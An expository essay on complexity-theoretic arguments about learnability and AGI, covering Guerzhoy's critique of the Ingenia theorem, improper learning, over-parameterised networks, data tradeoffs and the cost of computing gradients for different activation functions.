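Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024; journal version 2026), addresses whether human behaviour is one of those distributions. Guerzhoy points out that $\mathcal{D}$ has two meanings in the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, $\mathcal{D}$ can be any distribution that can be sampled efficiently, including Hirahara's encrypted secrets.

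The reduction works only if $M$ can learn from Hirahara's examples. A method that learns to behave like a person need not be able to learn from them, so running it on them may produce nothing useful, and then the reduction does not give a solver for Perfect-vs-Chance. If AI-by-Learning instead requires a method that works for every distribution, the proof is correct, but the problem is misnamed, because it is the general problem of learning an arbitrary function from examples. Theorists have known since the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, some functions cannot be learned efficiently.

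Guerzhoy shows the error in another way by replacing human behaviour with image recognition. The mathematics of the proof uses no facts about people, so the same proof would also show that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable. This is false, because neural networks have learned to classify ImageNet well since 2012.

The objection seems decisive to me. Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that engineers don't know the distribution of human behaviour in advance and so need a method that works whatever it turns out to be. But a method can work on a great many possible distributions, including ours, and still fail on encrypted secrets. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that such data lack. A person's chess moves, for instance, nearly always obey the rules of chess. As Guerzhoy (2026) explains in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language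 Model Skepticism*, the theorem does establish that, under standard assumptions, there are functions with efficiently sampled examples that systems like language models cannot learn.

Van Rooij and Guest, two of the original authors, have since restated the conclusion without answering this objection. In their 2025 preprint, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that the sun will die out before anyone creates human-level AI by machine learning, and that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour in any reliable way. They also conceded in a footnote that systems may mimic people on clearly bounded tasks. In the 2026 journal version, they kept the remark about the sun but wrote that systems "cannot realistically" approximate human behaviour in any reliable "domain-general" way, that is, across all the kinds of situation that people handle.

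That concession narrows the claim considerably, but the theorem doesn't justify the restriction. Its proof doesn't distinguish narrow tasks from general ones, and Hirahara's secrets are about as narrow as a task can be.

Van Rooij and Guest also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a system that predicted human behaviour perfectly might explain nothing about how people think, just as tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. This gives psychologists a reason not to treat language models as theories of the mind, but it doesn't limit what the models can learn to do.

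### What happens when the model may grow

AI-by-Learning limits the program's length to $K$. Van Rooij and colleagues note that Ingenia can buy more memory and raise $K$, and that engineers assume their approach will keep working as $K$ grows. The theorem does not contradict that assumption, because a larger $K$ makes Hirahara's hard cases easy.

Hirahara remarks that finding some program that fits the examples is easy and takes only Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also fit them. In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, and in Hirahara's other cases, the label is a parity function of the input bits. A program for a parity function needs to list the relevant positions, which takes one bit for each input bit.

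Suppose the inputs are a million bits long, so the list takes 125 kilobytes. The learner can predict the label of any new input that is a combination of earlier inputs, because its label is the same combination of their labels. At most a million inputs can fail to be combinations of earlier ones, so over a hundred million examples the learner errs at most 1% of the time. The computation takes polynomial time.

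If Ingenia may use 125 kilobytes, plus a little extra for the rest of the program, the hard cases with million-bit inputs stop being hard. In these cases, $K$ has to be smaller than roughly the length of a single input, whereas engineers use models with billions of weights. Hirahara proved that the problem stays hard even if the program may be somewhat longer than the shortest good one, but the factor by which it may be longer grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$.

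Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, studied how far this kind of hardness extends when a learner must estimate the length of the shortest program that predicts most labels correctly. The answer depends on $\ell$, roughly the number of bits of outside help a sampler needs to produce one example. The problem is NP-hard if the estimate may be too large by a factor of nearly $\ell$. If it may be too large by a factor of a sufficiently large constant times $\ell$, the problem is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs, and much of cryptography depends on them.

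If cryptography is secure, some data remain unlearnable however large the model is, such as the outputs of a cipher with a secret key. Hirahara notes that Valiant (1984) already drew this link between cryptography and learning in the paper that founded the theory of learning. One could prove a version of the Ingenia Theorem this way, with $K$ limited only by what an efficient learner can write down, but it would no longer follow from NP-hardness. Hirahara cites a result of Applebaum, Barak and Xiao that the usual kinds of reduction cannot prove unrestricted learning NP-hard unless much of what complexity theorists believe is wrong. The new version would still concern arbitrary distributions, so Guerzhoy's objection would also apply to it.

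### Hard problems that computers solve anyway

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern gives a more general reply to arguments from complexity. The essay responds to Ramez Naam's argument that AI will never get far ahead of people because the tasks that matter are computationally hard, so each increase in intelligence takes more computation than the last. Gwern answers that complexity theorems usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, and that people rarely need exact solutions or solutions to the worst cases.

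The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet programs have found provably shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Logistics companies plan routes with similar programs every day. Engineers can also change a problem to make it easier, for example by marking a warehouse floor so that robots always know where they are.

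Most of these escapes don't work against the Ingenia Theorem. It allows the learner to be random, fail most of the time and return a program that barely beats chance, and the problem is still hard for arbitrary distributions. Two points in Gwern's reply survive, namely that the worst case differs from the typical one and that the program could be bigger. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues is weak on the same two points.

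Gwern adds that small advantages can have large effects. By the standard rating formula, the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that is its probability of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. So even if hard problems limited AI to a slight advantage over people on each decision, the overall results could be very lopsided. This is a good answer to Naam, though it doesn't address whether human-level AI is learnable.

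Guerzhoy argues that evolution is a further reason to doubt that producing human-level intelligence is intractable. If a physical process on Earth produced people, and no efficient process could do so, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The simplest conclusion is that the task is tractable. This argument counts against the broad claim that making minds is infeasible. It is weaker against the claim about learning from examples, because evolution took billions of years and tested organisms in the world, rather than learning from examples of human behavior.

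### The prediction about scaling

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems may handle simple situations but cannot scale up to situations of human complexity, because the resources required become astronomical. NP-hardness can't support a prediction this specific, even for a problem to which it applies, because it describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit and doesn't give a value of $n$ at which the difficulty begins. So the theorem doesn't show that everyday situations are large enough to be difficult.

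By late 2026, AI systems had gone far beyond simple situations. Aaronson reported in the November 2026 blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that AI wrote the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released that month, which settled a question open since the late 1970s. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that machine learning cannot capture capacities such as reasoning and problem-solving. In June 2026, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* said that AI had brought most of the good consequences people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remained unbroken. One would expect this pattern if encrypted data are hard to learn from and most of the data people care about are not.

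One defence of the prediction keeps the claim that AI will differ from people but gives up the claim that its performance cannot scale. The argument is that the definition requires human-like behaviour, and a system could outdo mathematicians and still behave unlike people elsewhere. Van Rooij and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which language models did badly on rarer features of language. Such differences may well persist, since nobody trains these systems purely to imitate people.

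It is also unclear what evidence could count against the claim that AI cannot be human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues write that people who find their AI very human-like have not tested it critically enough. If a failed test confirms the theorem and a passed test shows only that the test was too easy, testing cannot settle the matter. The definition itself is more useful because it sets a standard that can be checked. Present systems' replies to long and varied prompts are acceptable far more often than random strings would be.

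### What a sound theorem would need

A theorem limiting what AI can learn from human data would need a mathematical definition of that data. Guerzhoy counts this among the fundamental barriers to a repair, since no one can prove a reduction to a problem whose central object is defined only informally.

Such a theorem would also need to cover a family of distributions, because any single distribution that some program imitates well has a trivial learner, which ignores the data and prints that program. This learner counts even if nobody knows which program to print, because hardness means that no efficient algorithm exists, known or unknown. The family could be the behaviour of all the people, or all the societies, that could have existed. The theorem would then have to show that no efficient learner succeeds on typical members of the family, since failure on one contrived person who behaves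 like a cipher would prove little.

Learners also have built-in preferences, known as inductive biases, which make some functions easier for them to learn than others. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs because they look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. A learner with the right bias for human behaviour could succeed where a blind search would fail. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever find such a bias and that there is no proof human-level AI is inevitable, but sees no proof of the opposite either.

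An alternative is to look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms by hand, and some algorithms are hard to infer from their inputs and outputs. Guerzhoy doubts that this is enough, because people have limited working memory and usually write down their intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. A theorist could remove the steps from the data, or have people encrypt messages with a secret key that the learner never sees. Prediction would then be impossible for other people too, so a system that failed at it would be no less human-like.

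For the theorem to matter in practice, there would therefore have to be a commonly used skill that is easy to exercise but that no efficient learner could acquire from examples of its use, even with the steps shown. Guerzhoy suspects that the known algorithms complex enough to qualify already exist as Python code. If that code is in the training data, the learner does not have to infer the algorithm from examples.

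## The view that practice solves an easier problem

The theorems about finding the best weights concern algorithms that must reach the lowest possible loss on a specified network for any dataset. Engineers don't need such an algorithm. They choose the network themselves and can enlarge it if training goes badly. They can often gather more data, and they want good predictions on new inputs rather than the best possible weights. Livni and colleagues see no reason to stick to one architecture when the goal is a good predictor, since a different one may do almost as well.

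This argument works only if such freedoms can make an intractable problem tractable. The classic proof that they can is about logical rules and dates from the same year as Judd's loading theorem.

### Changing the form of the answer

*Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (Pitt and Valiant, 1988) proves that rules like the earlier example, "(dry and warm) or (dry and weekend) or (holiday)", are hard for a proper learner and easy for an improper one. A rule with three alternatives is called a three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula.

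For three terms, the hardness proof can start from the problem of colouring a map with three colours. The lecture notes *Theory of Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning* (Juba and Lu, 2015) work through this version. Each region of the map becomes one yes/no feature. Each region also gives an example with label 1, in which that region's feature is 0 and all the others are 1. Each border gives an example with label 0, in which the features of the two neighbouring regions are 0 and all the others are 1.

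Take a map of four regions in which every pair shares a border except regions 3 and 4. Region 1 gives the example 0111 with label 1, and the border between regions 1 and 2 gives 0011 with label 0. Colour region 1 red, region 2 blue, and regions 3 and 4 green. Each colour gives one alternative, which requires the features of all regions *without* that colour:

$$(x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \;\vee\; (x_1 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \;\vee\; (x_1 \wedge x_2).$$

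Every region's example satisfies the alternative for its own colour. A border's example could satisfy an alternative only if the two regions it separates had the same colour. They have different colours, so it satisfies none. The rule therefore fits all the data.

Conversely, any three-term rule that fits the data gives a colouring, in which each region gets the colour of an alternative that accepts its example. Suppose two neighbours, $i$ and $j$, got the same colour. Their shared alternative accepts one example with $x_i = 0$ and another with $x_i = 1$, so it can't depend on $x_i$, and for the same reason it can't depend on $x_j$. It would therefore also accept the border's example, which has label 0, so the rule wouldn't fit the data. If regions 3 and 4 shared a border too, the map would need four colours, and no three-term rule would fit.

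An improper learner avoids this difficulty by outputting a 3-CNF formula, a list of clauses with up to three conditions each. On the map data, it keeps the clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$", because no region's example has two zeros, and this clause rejects the example for the border between regions 1 and 2. A similar clause rejects the example for every other border, so the learner fits the data of every map, including maps that need four colours. Fitting the data therefore doesn't show whether a map can be coloured with three colours, and the NP-hardness of that problem does not rule out an efficient learner of this kind.

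Learning needs more data when the set of possible answers is larger. With 100 features there are $27^{100}$ ways to write a three-term rule, since each feature can be required, forbidden or absent in each term. Specifying one takes about 475 bits. Specifying a 3-CNF formula can take about 1.3 million bits, one for each possible clause. The number of examples in the standard guarantee is proportional to the number of bits, so it can be about 2,800 times as large for 3-CNF formulas.

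Letting an algorithm give a slightly longer answer of the same form may not make learning easy. Pitt and Valiant showed that, for every $k \geq 4$, rules with $k$ alternatives remain hard to learn even when the answer may have up to $2k-3$. For example, an algorithm whose answers may have up to 17 alternatives can't efficiently learn every rule that has ten.

The blog post *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* gives an even starker example, which the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro supplied. Each input is a clause with three conditions over $n$ variables, and its label is 1 if a hidden true/false assignment to the variables satisfies it. A learner that must output an assignment has to solve 3-SAT, but one that may output any predictor can store the most common label for each clause in a table. For 20 variables the table has at most 64,000 entries, and it works even if some labels are wrong.

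Such a change of form isn't always available for neural networks. Blum and Rivest's three-neuron network computes the intersection of two halfspaces, so it outputs 1 when a point lies on the correct side of each of two flat boundaries. Adding products of pairs of inputs made the datasets in their proof easy, but it doesn't help with every dataset such a network can label. According to *An Introduction to the Theory of Machine Learning*, lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, no trick like the one for DNF is known for this class.

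### Making the network larger

The change of form that engineers use most is over-specification, training a network larger than the task needs. Livni and colleagues explain why training becomes easy when the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. If all the weights below the output are chosen at random and kept fixed, the hidden neurons turn each example into a list of numbers, and these lists are usually linearly independent. Training then only has to find the output weights, which is a standard problem with fast algorithms when the loss is convex.

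Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the hidden neurons compute $\max(0,x)$, $\max(0,x-1)$ and $\max(0,x-2)$. Their outputs are $(1,0,0)$, $(2,1,0)$ and $(3,2,1)$. For the labels 5, 0 and 7, the output weights 5, −10 and 12 give a perfect fit, and we can solve for them one at a time. Other labels would be just as easy to fit. Set Splitting and map colouring can't make this problem hard, because the algorithm never has to search for good hidden weights.

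Livni and colleagues warned that networks this large would overfit in any reasonable scenario, since they can fit random labels as easily as true ones. They took the observation as a sign that training gets gradually easier as networks grow, and tested this at realistic sizes. They labelled random 150-dimensional inputs with a random network of 60 hidden ReLU neurons, then used SGD to train networks with 60, 120, 240 and 480 hidden neurons on these data. SGD converged much faster on the larger networks, although 60 neurons were enough to fit the data perfectly. Because the labels came from a random network, the experiment doesn't show that size helps as much with other targets.

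The warning about overfitting turned out to be too pessimistic. In *An essay on optimization mystery of deep learning*, Golikov (2019) trained a convolutional network on 4,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, and then widened every layer. The wider networks needed fewer steps to fit the training images, and their accuracy on new images did not fall.

Livni and colleagues also proved that a larger network can nearly match the loss of the best small one. Their guarantee covers networks with one hidden layer and a squared activation, $z^2$, with limits on the weights. The algorithm adds hidden neurons one at a time, finding each new neuron's weights with a fast matrix calculation and then refitting the output weights. To come within $\epsilon$ of the loss of the best network with $k$ hidden neurons, it needs slightly more than $2\beta k^2/\epsilon$ neurons,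 where $\beta$ measures how sharply the loss curves. With $\beta = 1$, $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is about 2,000 neurons, compared with ten in the small network. In a pedestrian recognition test with 100,000 training images and 40 hidden neurons, the algorithm ran much faster than SGD on the same architecture and had slightly lower error on new images.

Some of their other positive results give running-time bounds that are polynomial but too large to be useful in practice. Networks of fixed depth with the squared activation compute polynomials of limited degree, so a learner can treat every product of inputs up to that degree as a separate feature and fit one weight to each. Livni and colleagues used this idea to show that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are learnable in polynomial time if the weights into each neuron are small enough. When the sizes of the weights into each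 neuron sum to at most 3, the bound grows at least as fast as roughly the 55th power of the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, that power is $10^{110}$.

### Very wide networks and fixed kernels

In the argument with random hidden weights, the algorithm trains only the output layer. Later theorems cover gradient descent on the hidden weights. The best known, by Du and colleagues, applies to a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and random initial weights. If the layer is wide enough and no two inputs are parallel, gradient descent very probably drives the training loss to zero at an exponential rate.

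Golikov explains the proof through the network's predictions on the training examples. Let $u$ be the list of predictions and $y$ the list of labels. Under gradient descent with tiny steps,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = H\,(y-u), \qquad H_{ij} = (x_i\cdot x_j)\times\big(\text{fraction of hidden neurons active on both } x_i \text{ and } x_j\big),$$

where an active neuron is one with a positive weighted sum. $H$ describes how a step that corrects one prediction changes the others. Training succeeds if every pattern of errors shrinks at some minimum rate, which is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$.

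If two inputs of length 1 are at an angle of 60 degrees, then in a very wide network with random weights, half the neurons are active on each input and a third on both. The diagonal entries of $H$ are then 1/2 and the others are 1/6. The errors shrink at rate 2/3 if both predictions are wrong by the same amount, and at rate 1/3 if they are wrong by opposite amounts. The slower rate approaches zero as the angle does, because it is hard for the network to give different outputs to nearly identical inputs.

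$H$ could still change during training so that some pattern of errors stops shrinking. Du and colleagues rule this out by making the network so wide that no neuron has to move far. Their theorem requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of examples, or roughly $10^{18}$ neurons for a thousand examples. This width is sufficient, but ordinary training succeeds with far less. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) cites a follow-up paper called *Quadratic suffices for over-parametrization via matrix Chernoff bound*.

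A more serious objection is that a network whose $H$ barely changes behaves like a much simpler method. That method compares a new input with each training example, using a fixed measure of similarity called a kernel, and predicts a weighted sum of the results. Such a network doesn't learn new features of the data, and many researchers regard feature learning as the main advantage of deep networks.

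Furman and colleagues explain why this matters for hardness. A kernel method that needs an enormous number of examples to learn a target also needs an enormous number of comparisons to make one prediction. Kernel models therefore contain no functions that take little computation to evaluate but many examples to learn, whereas ordinary neural networks do. A proof that treats a network as a kernel method leaves out these hard targets because a kernel model can't represent them with little computation. The proof therefore doesn't explain how real networks learn when the functions they can represent include such targets.

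The theorem of Du and colleagues also holds for any labels of bounded size, including labels chosen by coin toss. So it explains why wide networks can fit their training data, but it can't by itself explain why they predict well on new data. It explains even less about language models, which train on trillions of words but have far fewer than a trillion neurons in any layer.

### Gathering more data

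More data can also make learning faster. Although each extra example is something more to fit, it can contain information that the learner would otherwise have to compute.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, construct a problem in which the effect is extreme. For each logical formula with $n$ variables that has a solution, they take the first solution in alphabetical order and encode it with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the solution can be recovered even if some bits are wrong. The target function for a formula takes a formula and a position as input. It outputs the encoded bit at that position if the input formula is the target's own, and 0 otherwise.

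Suppose many of the examples contain the target's formula. Any learner can identify the formula from a single one with label 1, and a learner with unlimited time can then solve it and predict every label. A learner with a number of examples proportional to $n$ can skip this work and look the answers up, because the labels already contain most of the encoded solution.

An efficient learner that needed few examples could be used to solve formulas quickly. If it needed only 20, we could pick 20 random positions in the encoding of a formula's unknown solution and run the learner on each of the $2^{20}$ possible sets of labels, about a million. After each run, we would decode the learner's predictions and check whether the result satisfies the formula. One of the sets of labels is correct, so one of the runs will probably find the solution. If the number of examples grows only like the logarithm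 of $n$, the number of runs is polynomial in $n$, so such a learner exists only if randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. If the number of examples grows like $n$, the number of runs grows exponentially and the argument no longer works.

Under the stronger assumption that solving such formulas takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms, the transition is sharp. With some small multiple of $n$ examples, every learner needs exponential time, but with a larger multiple, learning is possible in time proportional to $n$.

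The lower bound also holds for improper learners, so enlarging the network would not help. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found a barrier to such NP-hardness proofs. Blanc and colleagues avoid it because their hardness result applies only to learners with limited data.

The problem is artificial and built from formulas rather than neural networks, but it shows that a problem that is hard on a small dataset need not be hard on a larger one.

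### Choosing a network that can be trained exactly

Engineers can also look for architectures for which finding the best weights is tractable. Brand and colleagues (2023; full version 2026), for example, gave an algorithm that finds the best weights for ReLU networks of constant size in which every hidden neuron has out-degree 1, meaning it sends its output to exactly one other neuron. The network can have several layers and several outputs, whereas the earlier algorithm by Arora and colleagues handled only one hidden layer and one output.

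The algorithm starts by removing redundant weights. If a hidden ReLU neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 4 and outgoing weight 3, multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by 3 and setting the outgoing weight to 1 leaves the function unchanged. Every weight beyond the first layer can therefore be 1 or −1, which leaves a limited number of combinations to try.

Next, the algorithm goes through the ways each neuron can divide the data into examples on which it is active and examples on which it outputs 0. A first-layer neuron has a flat boundary, which limits the number of possible divisions. For 100 different points on a line there are 200, compared with $2^{100}$ ways to split the points without restriction. For a deeper neuron, the algorithm groups the examples by which earlier neurons are active on them. Within each group the earlier layers act as a linear function plus a constant,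 so the deeper neuron's boundary is flat there too.

Once the signs and divisions are fixed, the network's outputs depend linearly on the remaining weights. Standard methods can then find the lowest squared loss in polynomial time. The algorithm does this for every combination and keeps the best result.

The method needs the out-degree condition. If a neuron had outgoing weights 3 and 5, absorbing the 3 into its incoming weights would leave outgoing weights of 1 and 5/3. In general, this second weight could be any real number, so the algorithm could not try every possibility, and treating it as an unknown would bring back products of unknown weights.

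Brand and colleagues can convert any other constant-size network into one that meets the condition. They work backwards from the last hidden layer, replacing each neuron that feeds several others with copies that each feed one. A network with three hidden layers of ten neurons and one output grows from 30 hidden neurons to 1,110. The larger network has the same depth and can compute everything the original can, so its best loss is at least as low. The copies may end up with different weights, which can make the loss lower still.

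The larger network has a polynomial-time training algorithm, but it is too slow to use. With $m$ examples, $d$ inputs and $w$ hidden and output neurons, the bound on its running time is roughly $m^{d\,w\,2^w}$, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Converting a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output gives $w=7$ and an exponent of about 1,800. Brand and colleagues compare the conversion to improper learning and warn that the larger network may predict new data less well. Ganian, Sommer and Sorge (2026), in *Tractability via Low Dimensionality*, study similar questions for quantized networks, whose weights can take only a limited set of values.

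These results show that hardness for one architecture needn't carry over to another that can compute the same functions. They don't explain the success of gradient descent, since nobody trains networks by trying every division of the data. Engineers also don't have to find the smallest suitable network, a task Lee proved NP-hard. Lee takes this theorem to support choosing architectures by heuristics.

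### Why a larger network cannot always help

If enlarging the network always removed the hardness, gradient descent on a large enough network could learn anything a computer can quickly compute. Livni and colleagues proved that, for any time limit $T$, some architecture with depth proportional to $T$ and size proportional to $T^2$ can, with suitable weights, compute every yes/no function that a program can compute in $T$ steps. The number of examples needed grows only polynomially with $T$. Finding good weights would then be the only obstacle to learning every efficiently computable function, including the output of a cipher with a secret key.

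Making a network larger doesn't make every function learnable. If cryptography is secure, its ciphers can't be learned, however large the network. Gradient descent also has a limit that doesn't depend on cryptography. A ReLU network of modest size can represent any parity function, but Furman and colleagues point out that full-batch gradient descent can't learn the whole class in polynomially many steps, even with a larger network of polynomial size.

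Even small networks can produce data that is hard to learn. Livni and colleagues studied examples labelled by a network with one hidden layer, in which the number of hidden neurons grows, however slowly, with the number of input variables. Under an assumption about average-case hardness, every efficient learner fails to predict such data well for some choice of weights and some distribution of inputs. The result holds for sigmoid and ReLU networks, even if the weights into each neuron can grow only in proportion to the number of input variables. The labelling network predicts the data perfectly, and the learner may use a network of any size it can run, so the difficulty does not come from noisy labels or from limiting the size of the learner's network.

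The objection refutes the claim that enlarging the network is a general solution, but much of the view survives. The theorems of Judd, Blum and Rivest and their successors concern fitting data with a prescribed network, so they don't constrain engineers who can change the network, and a large enough network can always fit its training data. Whether it then predicts well depends on the target. Furman and colleagues argue that an explanation of deep learning that would work equally well for every target must be wrong, because some targets are unlearnable. The view therefore needs an account of which targets engineers encounter. Pitt and Valiant left room for one in 1988, when they noted that their proofs establish hardness only for particular distributions and that learning might still be feasible under natural ones.

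## The view that hard gradients explain the choice of activation function

Gradient descent has to compute a gradient at every step, even if a larger network, more data or a different architecture makes good weights easier to find. In February 2026, Doron-Arad and Mossel showed that how hard it is to compute that gradient exactly depends on the activation function, and suggested that this may help explain why engineers prefer piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU.

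### The cost of long numbers

The theorems that place training in ∃ℝ use the real-number model, which counts adding or multiplying two numbers as one step however many digits they have. The bit model counts the work done on each binary digit. The two models give similar step counts while numbers stay short, and very different ones when they grow long.

A network can have thirty layers of one neuron each, with every weight equal to 1 and every neuron squaring its input. On the input 3, the layers output 9, 81, 6,561 and so on, up to $3^{2^{30}}$. In the real-number model, this computation takes thirty steps. In binary, though, the last number has about 1.7 billion digits and fills more than 200 megabytes. With sixty layers, it would fill more than 200 million gigabytes.

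If the neurons are ReLUs instead and every weight is 3, the last layer outputs $3^{31}$, which has 50 binary digits. A product has about as many digits as its factors combined. A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a weight, so it adds about as many digits as the weight has, whereas a squaring layer multiplies its input by itself and roughly doubles the number of digits.

A very long number can still be easy to work with. Squaring 2 thirty times gives a number that, in binary, is a 1 followed by about a billion zeros, and a computer only has to store how many zeros there are. Doron-Arad and Mossel call this kind of growth benign. Their hard networks mix multiplication with addition and subtraction, which produces digits that no short calculation could predict.

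### Polynomial and piecewise-linear activations

The hardness results cover deep networks in which each neuron either outputs its weighted sum unchanged or applies a fixed polynomial of degree two or more to it. The weights are fractions whose written length can grow at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

Training these networks is #P-hard, even with any fixed promise gap, so an efficient algorithm could not even tell a total loss of at most 1 from a total loss of at least 1,000. The problem is probably not in NP, which means that nobody could efficiently check a proposed set of weights. If it were in NP, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of complexity classes above NP, would collapse to its second level, which theorists consider very unlikely.

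Computing a given binary digit of the gradient is #P-hard even when the network has a single input and a single output and the loss is the squared loss. Gradient descent can work without most of the digits, but it needs the sign, which determines whether a weight should go up or down. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that no efficient randomised algorithm always finds the sign, provided that randomised algorithms cannot efficiently solve every NP problem and that a conjecture about polynomials holds. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a polynomial can be computed with few arithmetic operations, then so can the product of its distinct irreducible factors, and a randomised algorithm can quickly find those operations. The result holds even if the slope is guaranteed to be either at least $b$ or at most $-b$, for a fixed $b$ that can be as large as one likes.

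With piecewise-linear activations, training in the bit model is only NP-complete. Exact gradients take polynomial time to compute because backpropagation uses a number of operations proportional to the number of examples times the number of connections, and the values involved never need too many bits.

The contrast between polynomial and piecewise-linear activations depends on depth. Three squaring layers make a number only eight times as long, and at any fixed depth an efficient algorithm can check proposed weights for either kind of activation.

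### Building a calculation into a network

The proofs start from arithmetic circuits. A circuit is a list of numbers that begins with 1, in which each later number is the sum, difference or product of two earlier ones. For example, 1, 2, 4, 16, 15 is a circuit because $2=1+1$, $4=2\cdot2$, $16=4\cdot4$ and $15=16-1$. A hundred steps can define a number with more digits than any computer could store. Eric Allender and colleagues had already proved that finding a chosen binary digit of a circuit's result is #P-hard.

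A network can carry out any circuit. Neurons that pass on their weighted sums handle addition and subtraction, using weights of 1 and −1. Squaring neurons handle multiplication, because

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{2}\big((x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2\big).$$

For 3 and 5, this gives $(64-9-25)/2 = 15$. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that every polynomial of degree two or more can also be used to multiply two numbers, if the network combines several copies of it with shifted inputs.

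To make the circuit's result $N$ appear in a gradient, the proof adds a connection with weight $w$ from the neuron that holds $N$ to a new output neuron. With a single example whose label is −1, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(wN+1)^2$. Its slope with respect to $w$ is $(wN+1)N$, which equals $N$ when $w=0$. Anyone who could find the sign or a chosen digit of the slope at $w=0$ could therefore find the same for $N$.

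If $w$ were 1, the network would output $N$ itself, so computing its predictions exactly would be as hard as computing its gradient. The difficulty therefore has little to do with gradients as such, and an engineer would run into it on the first forward pass, before training began.

The proof for the training problem adds examples that force the weights to carry out the circuit. These examples feed a value into every neuron and label every neuron's output, and each appears often enough that failing to fit it adds more to the loss than the promise gap. The remaining examples are copies of one input, and their loss is 0 if the chosen digit of $N$ is 1. The best weights are easy to find, since the reduction can write them down, but computing their loss is hard. In Blum and Rivest's theorem, by contrast, finding good weights for the three-neuron network is hard, although any proposed weights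 are easy to check.

The loss function in this proof extracts one binary digit of the output, which no ordinary loss does. With the hinge loss, a standard choice for classification, Doron-Arad and Mossel get a weaker result that relies on the sign being hard to find.

Keeping the numbers small does not remove the hardness. If the circuit starts from a tiny fraction instead of 1, and its additions are rescaled to match, every value stays between −1 and 1, but the digits to the right of the binary point still encode the same calculation. For instance, squaring 3/4 thirty times gives a number extremely close to zero that takes billions of digits to write exactly.

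### Computers that round

Real computers usually store each number in 32 or 16 bits and round after every operation, so they do not keep all these digits. Doron-Arad and Mossel point out that if an activation's output is rounded to a fixed number of bits, one forward and one backward pass take polynomial time, as long as the function and its slope are easy to compute. This covers both polynomials and ReLU, so the difference in running time between them disappears on actual hardware.

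A rounded calculation can be wrong. The largest number in the standard 32-bit format is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so the seventh layer's output in the squaring chain, $3^{128}$, already overflows to infinity. Subtraction causes subtler errors. In the same format, adding 1 to $3^{16}$ and then subtracting $3^{16}$ gives 0 instead of 1, because $3^{16}$ is about 43 million and the format cannot distinguish neighbouring whole numbers of that size. The result about signs needs subtraction, since a circuit that starts from 1 and only adds and multiplies always gives a positive number.

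The theorem therefore shows that rounded backpropagation must sometimes get the sign of an exact slope wrong. Such errors would matter in practice if they were common and training were sensitive to them. SGD works with noisy estimates of the gradient from small batches, so it can tolerate a good deal of error. Doron-Arad and Mossel do not claim that these sign errors are common. They say that exploding and vanishing gradients, where slopes become huge or tiny in deep networks, are not typically hard to compute in their sense.

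### Why engineers use ReLU

The size of the gradients gives a simpler reason to avoid polynomial activations. In a chain of ten squaring neurons with weights of 1, the slope of the output with respect to the input $x$ is $1024\,x^{1023}$. This is about $10^{491}$ at $x=3$ and about $10^{-44}$ at $x=0.9$, so no single step size suits both inputs. In a chain of ten active ReLUs with weights of 3, the slope is $3^{10}$, or 59,049, for every positive input, and a smaller initial weight would reduce it. Doron-Arad and Mossel's own illustration shows this effect in randomly initialised networks of increasing depth, with the weights scaled up by a factor of 3 in each layer. The gradients grew with depth for both activations, but much faster for $z^2$ than for ReLU. The experiment did not measure how long the gradients took to compute.

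Polynomial activations also limit which functions a network can approximate. At a fixed depth, the network computes a polynomial of limited degree no matter how wide it is, so it cannot closely approximate every continuous function. ReLU networks do not have this limit.

The history of ReLU doesn't fit the explanation well either. Engineers adopted it around 2011, mostly to replace the sigmoid and the similar tanh, which are not polynomials. Both curves flatten out for large inputs. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so a signal passing backwards through ten sigmoid layers with weights of 1 shrinks by a factor of at least a million. An active ReLU has slope 1, so it leaves the signal unchanged. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the 2012 paper that introduced the AlexNet image-recognition network, reports that networks with ReLUs trained several times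 faster than networks with tanh. In rounded arithmetic, computing one gradient takes polynomial time for any of these functions, so the gain came from needing fewer steps.

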